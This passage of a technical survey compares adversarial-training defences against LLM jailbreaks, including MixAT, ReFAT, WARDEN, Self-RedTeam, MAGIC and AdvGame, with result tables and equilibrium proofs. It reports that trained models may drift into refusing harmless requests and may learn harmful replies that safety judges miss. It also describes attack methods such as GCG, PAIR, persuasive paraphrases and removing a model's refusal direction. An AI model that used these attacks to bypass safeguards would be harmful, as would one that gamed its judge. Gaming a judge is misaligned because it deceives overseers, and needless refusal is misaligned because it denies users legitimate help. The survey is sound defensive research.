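Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The model processes a harmful request up to a chosen layer. The attack then uses gradient steps to search for a small change to the hidden states that makes a particular harmful reply more likely, and the remaining layers run on the changed states. Training teaches the model to refuse despite this change, using the same kinds of loss as CAT. The attack can change the hidden states at several layers at once. An earlier version by Casper and colleagues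 targeted no particular reply and, as Xhonneux and colleagues point out, searched only for changes that made the model's answer worse.

The case for attacking hidden states is that later layers represent a request's meaning more than its wording, so a small change there might have the same effect as an extensive rewrite of the text. Sheshadri and colleagues report better robustness than R2D2 with orders of magnitude less computation.

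Dékány and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with CAT on Llama 3 8B, using direct requests and six kinds of attack. At least one of these worked for 82.5% of harmful requests against CAT and 40% against the published model with latent adversarial training. Neither method was better against every attack. PAIR succeeded 70% of the time against CAT and 20% against the other model, while human-written jailbreaks succeeded 5% of the time against CAT and 25% against the other model.

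Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce the 40% figure. When they trained Llama 3 with the public code, at least one attack worked on 67.5% of requests. On Zephyr, this rate was 97.5% with one variant of the method and 52.5% with another, but the second variant also made the model refuse many harmless requests. The published Llama 3 model shows that latent adversarial training can work well, but the method seems hard to tune.

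### The refusal direction

Latent adversarial training searches for a new change to the hidden states for each attack. Other researchers found that one change disables refusals on almost any harmful request, so the search is unnecessary.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's hidden states over harmful requests and again over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of hidden states. If $\hat{r}$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, one can remove it from a hidden state $h$ by computing

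$$h' = h - (\hat{r}\cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

Removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from a hidden state of $(3, 4)$ gives $(0, 4)$, since only the component along that direction is removed. In 13 open chat models, removing the refusal direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu, Do and colleagues introduced in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2025), uses this removal as its attack. During training, they remove the direction while the model processes some of the harmful requests, and train the model to refuse them anyway. Because the direction can move as the model learns, they recompute it at intervals. The method therefore alternates between updating the attack and training the model, but computing the attack requires only averages, with no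 gradient search.

Yu and colleagues also found that different types of jailbreak weaken the hidden states along this same direction, which may explain why refusals transfer between attacks. A GCG suffix and a role-play prompt are very different as text, but if both suppress the same internal signal, a model that refuses without that signal should resist both. Embedding attacks may suppress it too, since they are optimised to make a harmful reply likely. That would help explain why CAT protects against GCG and AutoDAN.

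The explanation can't be complete, because refusals transfer unevenly. When Dékány and colleagues tested R2D2 on Zephyr, GCG never succeeded, but persuasive paraphrases of the same requests succeeded 65% of the time. Against CAT, AutoDAN succeeded 2.5% of the time and the paraphrases 40%. If all these attacks worked only by suppressing one signal, and training had taught the model to refuse without it, their success rates should have fallen together. Training may also teach a model to recognise features of a particular attack, such as a string of odd tokens at the end of the prompt, which would not help against a fluent paraphrase.

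### MixAT

MixAT, the method of Dékány and colleagues, addresses this weakness by combining two kinds of attack. It starts from a paraphrase of the harmful request and then shifts the paraphrase's embeddings:

$$\hat{x} = x' + \delta, \qquad x' \in \mathcal{R}(x), \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases. A language model writes them with an existing attack called PAP, which draws on 40 persuasion strategies, such as appeals to authority. Paraphrasing changes the request more than small shifts can, and the gradient steps then search around the paraphrase. By default, half of the training batches start from paraphrases and half from the plain requests.

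To find out whether the combination matters, Dékány and colleagues also trained on paraphrases alone, and on a mixture in which each batch contained either paraphrases or embedding attacks but never both together. They call the second method DualAT. These are their results on Zephyr 7B, with the last column showing the share of requests on which at least one attack worked:

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | At least one |
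|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% |
| MixAT with GCG | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Training on paraphrases almost stops PAP but leaves the model open to GCG, while CAT, which trains on embedding attacks, does the reverse. Either method alone leaves at least 70% of requests vulnerable to some attack. Using both lowers this to 22.5%, so most of the benefit comes from covering both kinds of attack.

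Applying the shifts to the paraphrases seems to help further. The difference between 22.5% and 15% is only three requests, but the gap was much larger at some other settings. With paraphrases in 20% of batches, at least one attack worked on 72.5% of requests after DualAT and on 20% after MixAT. Dékány and colleagues also measured how similarly the model represents the attacks. Shifted paraphrases were the least similar to the original requests and the most similar of the training attacks to GCG's prompts, which may be why they help against GCG even though MixAT does not train on it.

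MixAT also outperformed CAT on a larger test of 240 requests. This test left out GCG, which would have taken six days per model. At least one attack worked on 56.2% of requests for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. MixAT also did better on a bigger model, Qwen2.5 32B, where the figures with GCG included were 82.5% for CAT and 7.5% for MixAT.

Some of this robustness depends on the precision of the model's weights. Most of the tests used 4-bit weights in both training and evaluation. When Dékány and colleagues used full-precision weights for both, the share of requests on which at least one attack worked rose from 67.5% to 90% for their own CAT model and from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT.

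MixAT costs less than CAT because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760. Dékány and colleagues estimate $11 for MixAT on Zephyr and $20 for CAT, including the fee for generating paraphrases. Adding GCG attacks to 10% of the training mix raised the cost to about $80 but gave the best protection in the table. A developer who can afford some token search may therefore get better protection by adding a little of it than by relying on embedding attacks alone.

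### A theory of why embedding attacks help

Fu and Wang tried to prove that training on shifted embeddings protects against attacks on the input. They used the simplified system from the earlier proof about short suffixes, in which a linear transformer learns from $N$ solved regression examples. To this they added an embedding matrix, which converts each example into an embedding before the attention layer processes it.

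During training, the attacker can shift the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, the attacker can no longer touch the embeddings and instead shifts the last $M$ examples themselves, each by up to $\rho$. Fu and Wang prove that the error in this test is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

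where $d$ is the number of dimensions in an embedding. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, for example, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising it to 2 divides the term by 17.

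The proof shares several assumptions with the earlier one, such as linear attention and a special initial state, and none of these describes chat models well. It also requires the embeddings to have no more dimensions than the inputs, which is usually true of chat models if one treats each token as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item.

The result is limited in two ways. First, the bound depends on the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which may change with $\epsilon$. The bound falls as $\epsilon$ grows only if these values stay about the same. Second, under the formula for the trained model, predictions shrink towards zero as $\epsilon$ becomes very large. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attack because it ignores its input. The theory therefore shows how embedding attacks can make a model less sensitive, but not how a model can become robust and remain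 useful.

The bound does suggest a way to change CAT. Large singular values increase the numerator, and a small $\sigma_{\min}$ reduces the denominator, so it should help to bring them closer together. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss and call the result ER-CAT:

$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl(\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma}\bigr)^2$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ is the penalty weight (unrelated to the $\beta$ in CAPO). Singular values of 1, 2 and 3 give a sum of 2, while three equal values give zero.

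The tests of ER-CAT used six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and 100 harmful requests, with results averaged over five attempts for each attack. The measure of usefulness was how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success: CAT | GCG success: ER-CAT | Answers preferred: CAT | Answers preferred: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
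| Mistral 7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

With ER-CAT, Vicuna and Mistral gave much better answers, but PAIR attacks succeeded more often against both. Llama 2 was more robust, with little loss in answer quality. Llama 3.1 gave considerably worse answers and was only one percentage point more robust to GCG attacks.

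It is unclear how much of this comes from the penalty. Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, which could by itself make a model more helpful and less robust. They found no steady trend when they varied $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1, and suspect that the optimiser, which rescales gradients, cancels much of the effect. Comparing the two methods with the same adversarial weight would be a fairer test of the advice drawn from the theory.

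### WARDEN

MixAT changes the attacks and ER-CAT changes the embedding matrix. WARDEN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes how much each attack counts in the loss, without changing either of these. CAT averages the loss over all the harmful requests in a batch, so a rare attack that works very well can have little effect on the average when many others fail.

WARDEN imagines an opponent who can redistribute the weight among the examples to make the average loss as high as possible. The opponent must stay within a KL divergence $r$ of equal weights and pays a penalty, with strength $\kappa$, for departing from them. The best choice for the opponent is

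$$w_i = \frac{\exp(L_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(L_j/T)}, \qquad T = \lambda + \kappa$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The number $\lambda$ enforces the limit $r$, and $T$ acts as a temperature. A high temperature gives nearly equal weights, while a low one concentrates the weight on the hardest examples.

If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4, equal weighting gives each of them 25% of the weight. At temperature 1, the example with a loss of 4 gets $e^4/(3e + e^4)$, or about 87%, and the others get about 4% each. At temperature 10, it gets about 31% and the others about 23% each.

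The limit $r$ determines how much weight can shift to hard requests. Zhang and colleagues got their best results for CAPO on Mistral with a limit of about 0.1. In the example, that would cap the hard request's weight at about 46%, which corresponds to a temperature of about 3.2. With higher limits, attacks succeeded more often, possibly because training concentrated on too few examples.

One version of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ gradually along with the model, and the other calculates the best value for each batch. The table shows the average success rate over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The CAT and CAPO results come from Zhang and colleagues' own training runs, and the MixAT results come from the published model.

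| Model | Base method | Without WARDEN | Learned $\lambda$ | Calculated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 1.3% | 0% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% |

Without adversarial training, the averages were 85.6% on Zephyr and 85.0% on Mistral. WARDEN lowered the rate in every comparison, most of all for CAPO, which had the highest rate without it. On Zephyr, however, CAPO with WARDEN also refused about half of a set of harmless requests, so its lower rate may partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse. On Mistral, the improvement came with almost no extra refusals.

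The results depend heavily on $\lambda$. When Zhang and colleagues fixed it at 5 throughout training on Mistral, the average success rate was 53.6%, a worse result than CAPO without reweighting.

Unlike PAIR, none of the four attacks in the average rewrites a request in response to the model's refusals. Attacks that do this were among the most successful against CAT in Dékány and colleagues' tests, so WARDEN's averages probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks. WARDEN can only emphasise attacks that the base method generates, and with CAT or CAPO these are always small shifts of the original requests.

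## Training an attacker model alongside the defender

Embedding attacks stay close to an existing request. A second language model can rewrite the request completely, in words that a user could type, with one short generation instead of a long search. If this attacker model also learns which rewrites succeed, its attacks can adapt as the defender improves.

### MART and training in rounds

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker model and a target model in rounds. In each round, the attacker writes new prompts and the current target replies. According to a summary in *Transient Turn Injection* (2026), reward models, which score replies for qualities such as safety, then select the training data for both models. The attacker fine-tunes on prompts that drew unsafe replies, and the target fine-tunes on safe replies.

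After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe replies had fallen by 84.7% as scored by a reward model, but by only 53.7% as judged by human evaluators. A starting rate of 20%, for example, would fall to 3.1% by the first measure and 9.3% by the second. One possible reason for the gap is that reward models also selected the training data, so the target may have learned to write replies that score well without being safe.

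Ge and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. They suggested it for future work, along with attacks that unfold over a conversation. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the rounds to such conversations, and three methods from 2025 and 2026 added reinforcement learning.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

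In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues switch their single model between the two roles by changing its instructions. Each game has four steps:

1. The model receives the attacker's instruction and a seed request. It reasons in private and then writes a new version of the request.
2. The new version goes to the model again, now with the defender's instruction. The defender also reasons in private before it replies.
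3. A judge model, WildGuard, labels the rewritten request as harmful or harmless, labels the reply in the same way, and decides whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Both roles receive rewards based on these labels, and a single update changes the parameters that they share.

Half of the seeds skip the first step and go straight to the defender, so it also practises on plain requests. The central reward depends on the harmfulness of the reply:

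$$R_D = \begin{cases} +r & \text{if the reply is harmless} \\ -r & \text{if the reply is harmful} \end{cases} \qquad R_A = -R_D$$

Here $R_D$ is the defender's reward, $R_A$ is the attacker's, and $r$ is a fixed number. Each role gains exactly what the other loses. Further rewards cover appropriate refusals, the required output format and the attacker's faithfulness to its seed.

Neither role sees the other's reasoning. If the defender could read the attacker's plan, it would hardly need to examine the request, so it would learn little about disguised requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, private reasoning seems to have helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With it, the attack success rate on WildGuardTest, a set of jailbreaks and plain requests, was 3.5%, and the model answered 85.2% of harmless prompts that looked like attacks. Without it, those figures were 0.4% and 52.8%.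 On Qwen2.5 14B, the share of these harmless prompts answered hardly changed.

### Why each role needs its own average

Reinforcement learning converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an output was than usual. For role $P$ and token $t$, Liu and colleagues compute

$$A_{P,t} = R_P - \beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}, \qquad \hat{A}_{P,t} = \frac{A_{P,t}-\mathrm{mean}(A_P)}{\mathrm{std}(A_P)}$$

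where $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $T$ is the length of the output. The sum penalises drift away from the original model. Training makes tokens with a positive $\hat{A}$ more likely and tokens with a negative $\hat{A}$ less likely. The mean and the standard deviation come from one role's outputs only.

This helps because the rare, informative event gets the most weight in both roles. For example, suppose the defender gives nine harmless replies and one harmful reply in ten games with $r = 1$ and no penalty. Its rewards have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so each harmless reply gets an advantage of 0.33 and the harmful one gets −3. For the attacker, the one successful attack gets +3 and each failed attack gets −0.33.

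If the attacker and defender shared one mean, it would be zero, the standard deviation would be 1, and every advantage would be +1 or −1. Each of nine failed attacks would then have as much weight in the update as the one success. The attacker's updates would still point in the same direction on average over many batches, but individual updates would be much noisier. Liu and colleagues call the separate normalisation critical, although none of their main ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) tests training without it.

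### Results and cost of self-play

A training run takes about two to four hours on four H200 GPUs. On WildJailbreak, a set of attacks built from tactics that real users tried, the attack success rate fell from 86.4% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The training seeds were plain requests from the same collection rather than attacks. On WildGuardTest, the rate fell from 30.3% to 17.9% for Qwen and from 23.7% to 9.4% for Llama.

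When trained on the game rewards alone, Qwen2.5 14B became safer but much worse at ordinary conversation. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a stronger model, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained the models during the game on 30,000 ordinary prompts, with answers and reasoning from the original model. This raised the score to 38.1%, but also raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%.

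### MAGIC: two models that take turns

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for attacker and defender in *MAGIC*. They found that an ordinary chat model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests, so they first fine-tune the attacker on examples of its task.

The harmful examples come from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 440 harmful requests, each rewritten in 20 ways, such as role-play, slang, persuasion and translation. The benchmark contains only the original and rewritten requests, so Wen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the reasoning that might lead from one to the other. They added 20,000 harmless requests, which another model had rewritten to look suspicious.

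After this warm-up, attacker and defender take turns of 15 training steps, starting with the defender:

1. In the defender's turn, the attacker stays frozen and writes one attack for each seed. The defender writes four replies to it and learns from their rewards.
2. In the attacker's turn, the defender stays frozen. The attacker writes four attacks for each seed, the defender replies to each of them, and the attacker learns from the results.

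Both models learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares outputs within each group of four:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}$$

Suppose three replies to an attack are refusals with a reward of 1.5 and the fourth is a harmful answer with a reward of −1.5. The refusals get an advantage of 0.58 and the harmful answer gets −1.73. If all four replies earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero. The defender therefore learns only from attacks that work some of the time, and the attacker learns only from seeds where some of its attempts do better than others. An attacker that refuses to write attacks, or writes only attacks that always fail, leaves both models with little to learn from.

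However, the warm-up raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.0% to 19.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Its benefit was that the defender answered more of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks, up from 87.6% to 96.8%. Wen and colleagues argue that a capable attacker also writes more convincing harmless prompts, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything suspicious.

These are the attack success rates from the main comparison with Self-RedTeam. DAN is a set of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules. The HarmBench column uses attacks that others had computed in advance.

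| Model | Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 36.5% | 70.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-RedTeam | 25.5% | 44.2% | 32.3% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MAGIC | 2.3% | 19.8% | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 22.8% | 58.3% | 17.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Self-RedTeam | 6.5% | 40.2% | 13.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MAGIC | 0.9% | 7.6% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
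| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.7% | 65.9% | 51.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 9.4% | 21.4% | 23.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MAGIC | 1.2% | 14.7% | 5.0% | 1.7% |

MAGIC has the lowest rate in every column. On Qwen2.5 14B, the trade-off was a lower AlpacaEval 2 score than Self-RedTeam's (31.0% against 42.5%).

The Llama comparison is less reliable. Wen and colleagues copied the Self-RedTeam figures from Liu and colleagues instead of running that model themselves. They also report two different WildJailbreak rates for MAGIC on Llama, 14.7% in one table and 28.1% in the table of ablations. The higher rate would make MAGIC worse than Self-RedTeam. The ablations used WildGuard as the judge, but a change of judge does not explain the difference, because the row for the untrained model is identical in both tables.

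### Do shared parameters cause conflicting gradients?

Wen and colleagues argue that using one set of parameters for both attacker and defender limits Self-RedTeam. The two roles have opposed objectives, so the attacker's gradient may undo part of the defender's.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the attacker's gradient is $(1, -2)$ while the defender's is $(1, 2)$. Their sum is $(2, 0)$, so the second parameter does not change, even though each gradient alone would change it more than the first. Normalising each role's advantages doesn't remove this conflict. It can shrink the attacker's gradient to $(0.5, -1)$, for example, but the second components still have opposite signs. Normalisation addresses a separate problem, in which one role has noisier or larger updates than the other.

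But opposed rewards do not always produce opposed gradients. The attacker is rewarded for its rewritten requests and the defender for its replies, and the two roles have different instructions. A large model might learn both tasks with little interference, or even learn to recognise disguised requests by practising writing them, so the size of the conflict needs to be measured.

Comparing MAGIC with Self-RedTeam does not isolate the effect of sharing parameters between attacker and defender, because the methods differ in many other ways. MAGIC has a warm-up for the attacker, alternating turns, a different judge during training and no utility data. All of its ablations use separate models, so they don't test sharing either. A proper test would run one recipe twice, with and without shared parameters, and record the angle between the attacker's and defender's gradients.

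### AdvGame: separate models with separate aims

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to a shared model in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks given the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. The argument has some force because a user might reproduce the attacker's instruction. But writing a jailbreak doesn't require answering it, so the harm depends on what the rewritten request reveals.

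AdvGame trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender, at the same time instead of in turns. For each seed request, the attacker writes two versions, and the defender writes two replies to each version. A judge model picks the better reply in each pair, then compares the two attacks based on the winning replies. AdvGame trains both models on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

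The judge picks the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one, because Paulus and colleagues expect language models to be more reliable at comparing than at scoring. They also generate the outputs with a moving average of each model's recent parameters. This smooths out sudden changes in the opponent, and DPO can learn from outputs that the latest version of a model did not generate.

AdvGame also changes the attacker's objective, rewarding it when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. If the attacker's reward were simply the negative of the defender's, the attacker would be rewarded whenever the defender produced gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Under AdvGame's objective, the attacker gains nothing from confusing the defender unless the defender mistakes one kind of request for the other.

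A reward can be designed so that an attack that changes the meaning of its seed always ranks below one that preserves it. MAGIC's reward has no such check. If its attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless request and the defender answers, the attacker scores −0.5, apart from the reward for format. An attack that keeps the harmful meaning and is refused scores −1.5. The attacker can therefore improve its score by changing the seed's meaning.

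The following attack success rates for Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4o as the judge, help to separate the effects of these choices.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with DPO, full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full method, but replies scored one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
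| Full method, but no moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It uses separate models and the new attacker aims, but no pairwise comparisons. It does only slightly better than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench, but much better on WildJailbreak. Because it changes both parameter sharing and rewards, the comparison doesn't show which change helped, so it doesn't resolve the question of conflicting gradients either.

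The last two rows suggest that using separate attacker and defender models is not enough. Without the moving average, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests. How the judge compares outputs and how smoothly the opponent changes seem to matter at least as much as whether the attacker and defender share parameters.

Each AdvGame run could use 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or 768 GPU-hours, compared with at most about 16 GPU-hours for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's advantage was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where the success rate on DAN was 42.0%, against 32.3% for a Self-RedTeam model that Paulus and colleagues trained with the public code. The AdvGame model answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8% before training.

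AdvGame and MAGIC both improve greatly on Self-RedTeam for Qwen2.5 7B, but neither paper tests the other's model. AdvGame has the lower rate on WildJailbreak (8.5% compared with 19.8%), but the two figures come from different judges, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

### What the equilibrium theorems prove

Game theory gives a reason to expect this kind of training to protect against more than the attacks that come up during it. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe on every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own.

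Their proof uses a simplified reward: −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. Refusing earns at least 0. The defender tries to maximise the average reward and the attacker tries to minimise it. The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $y_0$.
2. The attacker could switch to sending $y_0$ every time, which would bring the average reward down to −1.
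3. No switch can help the attacker at equilibrium, so the average reward must already be −1.
4. But the defender could switch to refusing everything and earn at least 0. The defender would gain from this, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

The attacker may never send $y_0$, but it only needs to be able to, because any weakness it could exploit would give it a reason to change strategy.

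The proof treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed, whereas chat models usually choose their words partly at random. Wen and colleagues therefore restate the result as a guarantee about the average reward on each prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_D\sim\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid y_A)}\bigl[r(y_A,y_D)\bigr]\ge 0$$

Here $y_A$ is the prompt, $y_D$ is a reply and $\pi_D^*$ is the defender's strategy at equilibrium. This condition allows some unsafe replies. If a defender gives an excellent safe reply 90% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time, its average reward is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, but a user who asks ten times would probably get at least one harmful answer.

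This gap matters only for prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium. If the defender gave harmful replies to a prompt that the attacker does send, it could raise its average by replacing them with safe ones, so it would not be at equilibrium. Replacing harmful replies to other prompts would not change the average, so equilibrium does not require it.

MAGIC's theorem closes the gap with a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium. This requires the defender to give a best possible reply to every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. A refusal earns at least 0, so the best reply to any prompt also earns at least 0. If the defender sometimes gave a worse reply, it could raise its average by giving the best one instead. Every reply that it might give must therefore earn the maximum, and so

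$$r_D(y_A, y_D)\ge 0 \quad\text{whenever}\quad \pi_D^*(y_D\mid y_A) > 0$$

This guarantee covers each sampled reply, but it assumes more. The proof does not use the attacker. Safety on every prompt follows from assuming that the defender is already optimal on every prompt, which is close to what training is meant to achieve. A language model also normally gives every possible reply, including harmful ones, at least a tiny probability, so it can come close to this equilibrium but cannot reach it exactly unless the sampling procedure excludes unlikely words.

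Paulus and colleagues prove that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium in an idealised setting where each model can choose any probabilities it likes. Because AdvGame penalises departures from the original models, the best defender has the same form as the best model in the derivation of CAPO, which multiplies the original probability of each reply by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the reply's reward. With AdvGame's $\beta$ of 0.1, lowering a reply's reward by 1 makes it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely relative to other replies. If the original model gave a harmful reply nine times as often as a refusal, and the harmful reply's reward was lower by 1, harmful replies from the equilibrium defender would be rare but still possible, at about one for every 2,400 refusals.

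### Where the guarantees stop

An equilibrium theorem describes the end of the game but does not show that training reaches it. Alternating updates can cycle instead. For example, if a defender could block either role-play or ciphers but not both, the attacker would keep switching to the unblocked method, and the defender would keep switching to block it.

Self-RedTeam's actual rewards also differ from those in its proof. Liu and colleagues treat the additional rewards as constraints on the players and state that the theorem still applies. One of these constraints forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, but step 4 of the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything. The proof can be repaired by using a defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one, but this requires the model to tell the two apart, which is much harder than always refusing.

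The test results show that the models had not reached a safe equilibrium, because many attacks still succeeded by the standards of the judges used in training. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's rate of harmless replies settled near 100% during training, which they take as a sign that it was approaching the safe region. In testing, however, WildGuard, which had also supplied the training rewards, counted 48.9% of WildJailbreak attacks on their version of Qwen2.5 7B as successful. For MAGIC's version of that model, Qwen3Guard was the judge in both training and testing, and 19.8% of the attacks succeeded.

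A related test tried MAGIC's attacker on 600 harmful requests, with one rewrite per request. The trained attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time against the original Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker, and it also beat the untrained attacker against Llama, Mistral and Gemini models. But it succeeded only 9.0% of the time against the defender it had trained with, compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker. The difference is only nine requests, but the defender seems to have learned this attacker's style particularly well. A defender can therefore resist its training partner and still have weaknesses that another attacker would find.

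The theorems also assume that the attacker can send any prompt, but a trained attacker writes text that its starting model and training make likely. MAGIC's attacker did learn to combine techniques, such as adding role-play and then translating the request into French, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that its exploration depends heavily on the warm-up examples and the model's ability. AdvGame's penalty keeps attacks readable, so its attacker is very unlikely to produce the odd strings that GCG finds. GCG succeeded on 25.3% of requests against the Qwen version of AdvGame, while PAIR, which writes readable attacks, succeeded on 7.2%.

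Finally, "safe" in these theorems means that the judge model assigns a reward of at least zero. If the judge overlooks a type of harmful reply, the defender can give that reply at equilibrium without any penalty. Wen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on the same 320 plain HarmBench requests with two judges, and the share of requests that drew a harmful reply differed sharply after training:

| Training | Judged by Qwen3Guard | Judged by GPT-4o |
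|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

MAGIC removed more than 90% of the harmful replies as judged by Qwen3Guard, but slightly less than half as judged by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's more detailed scale, but the two judges agreed closely about the untrained model. The defenders may have partly learned to give harmful replies that safety classifiers miss, much as MART's target improved more when scored by a reward model than when rated by people. GPT-4o can make mistakes too, so human ratings would be needed to tell which judge is more accurate.

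Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B through self-play with Qwen3Guard as the judge, then tested it with WildGuard. The model was still much safer than before training, so the improvement is unlikely to come entirely from exploiting Qwen3Guard's errors. However, both judges are safety classifiers and may share some errors.

Even with a perfect judge, a model can meet the safety condition on every prompt by refusing every request, which makes it useless. Under MAGIC's rewards, for example, a defender that refuses a harmless request gains 1 for a harmless reply and loses 0.5 for the mistaken refusal. The total of 0.5 still counts as safe. An equilibrium rules out blanket refusal only if a helpful answer earns a higher reward than a refusal.

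## Keeping the model from refusing harmless requests

If every example in a training loop is an attack, refusing is always the right response. Training then doesn't teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so it can drift towards refusing everything. Developers can counter this by changing the rewards, the training data or the loss, or by correcting the model afterwards.

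### A reward for correct refusals

In Self-RedTeam, the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, the defender gains $r_h$ for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains $r_f$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses $r_f$ otherwise. In the table, both rewards are 1 and half of the requests are assumed to be harmful.

| Defender's policy | Harmful request | Harmless request | Average | Average without $r_f$ |
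|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answer | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only harmful requests | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 1 |

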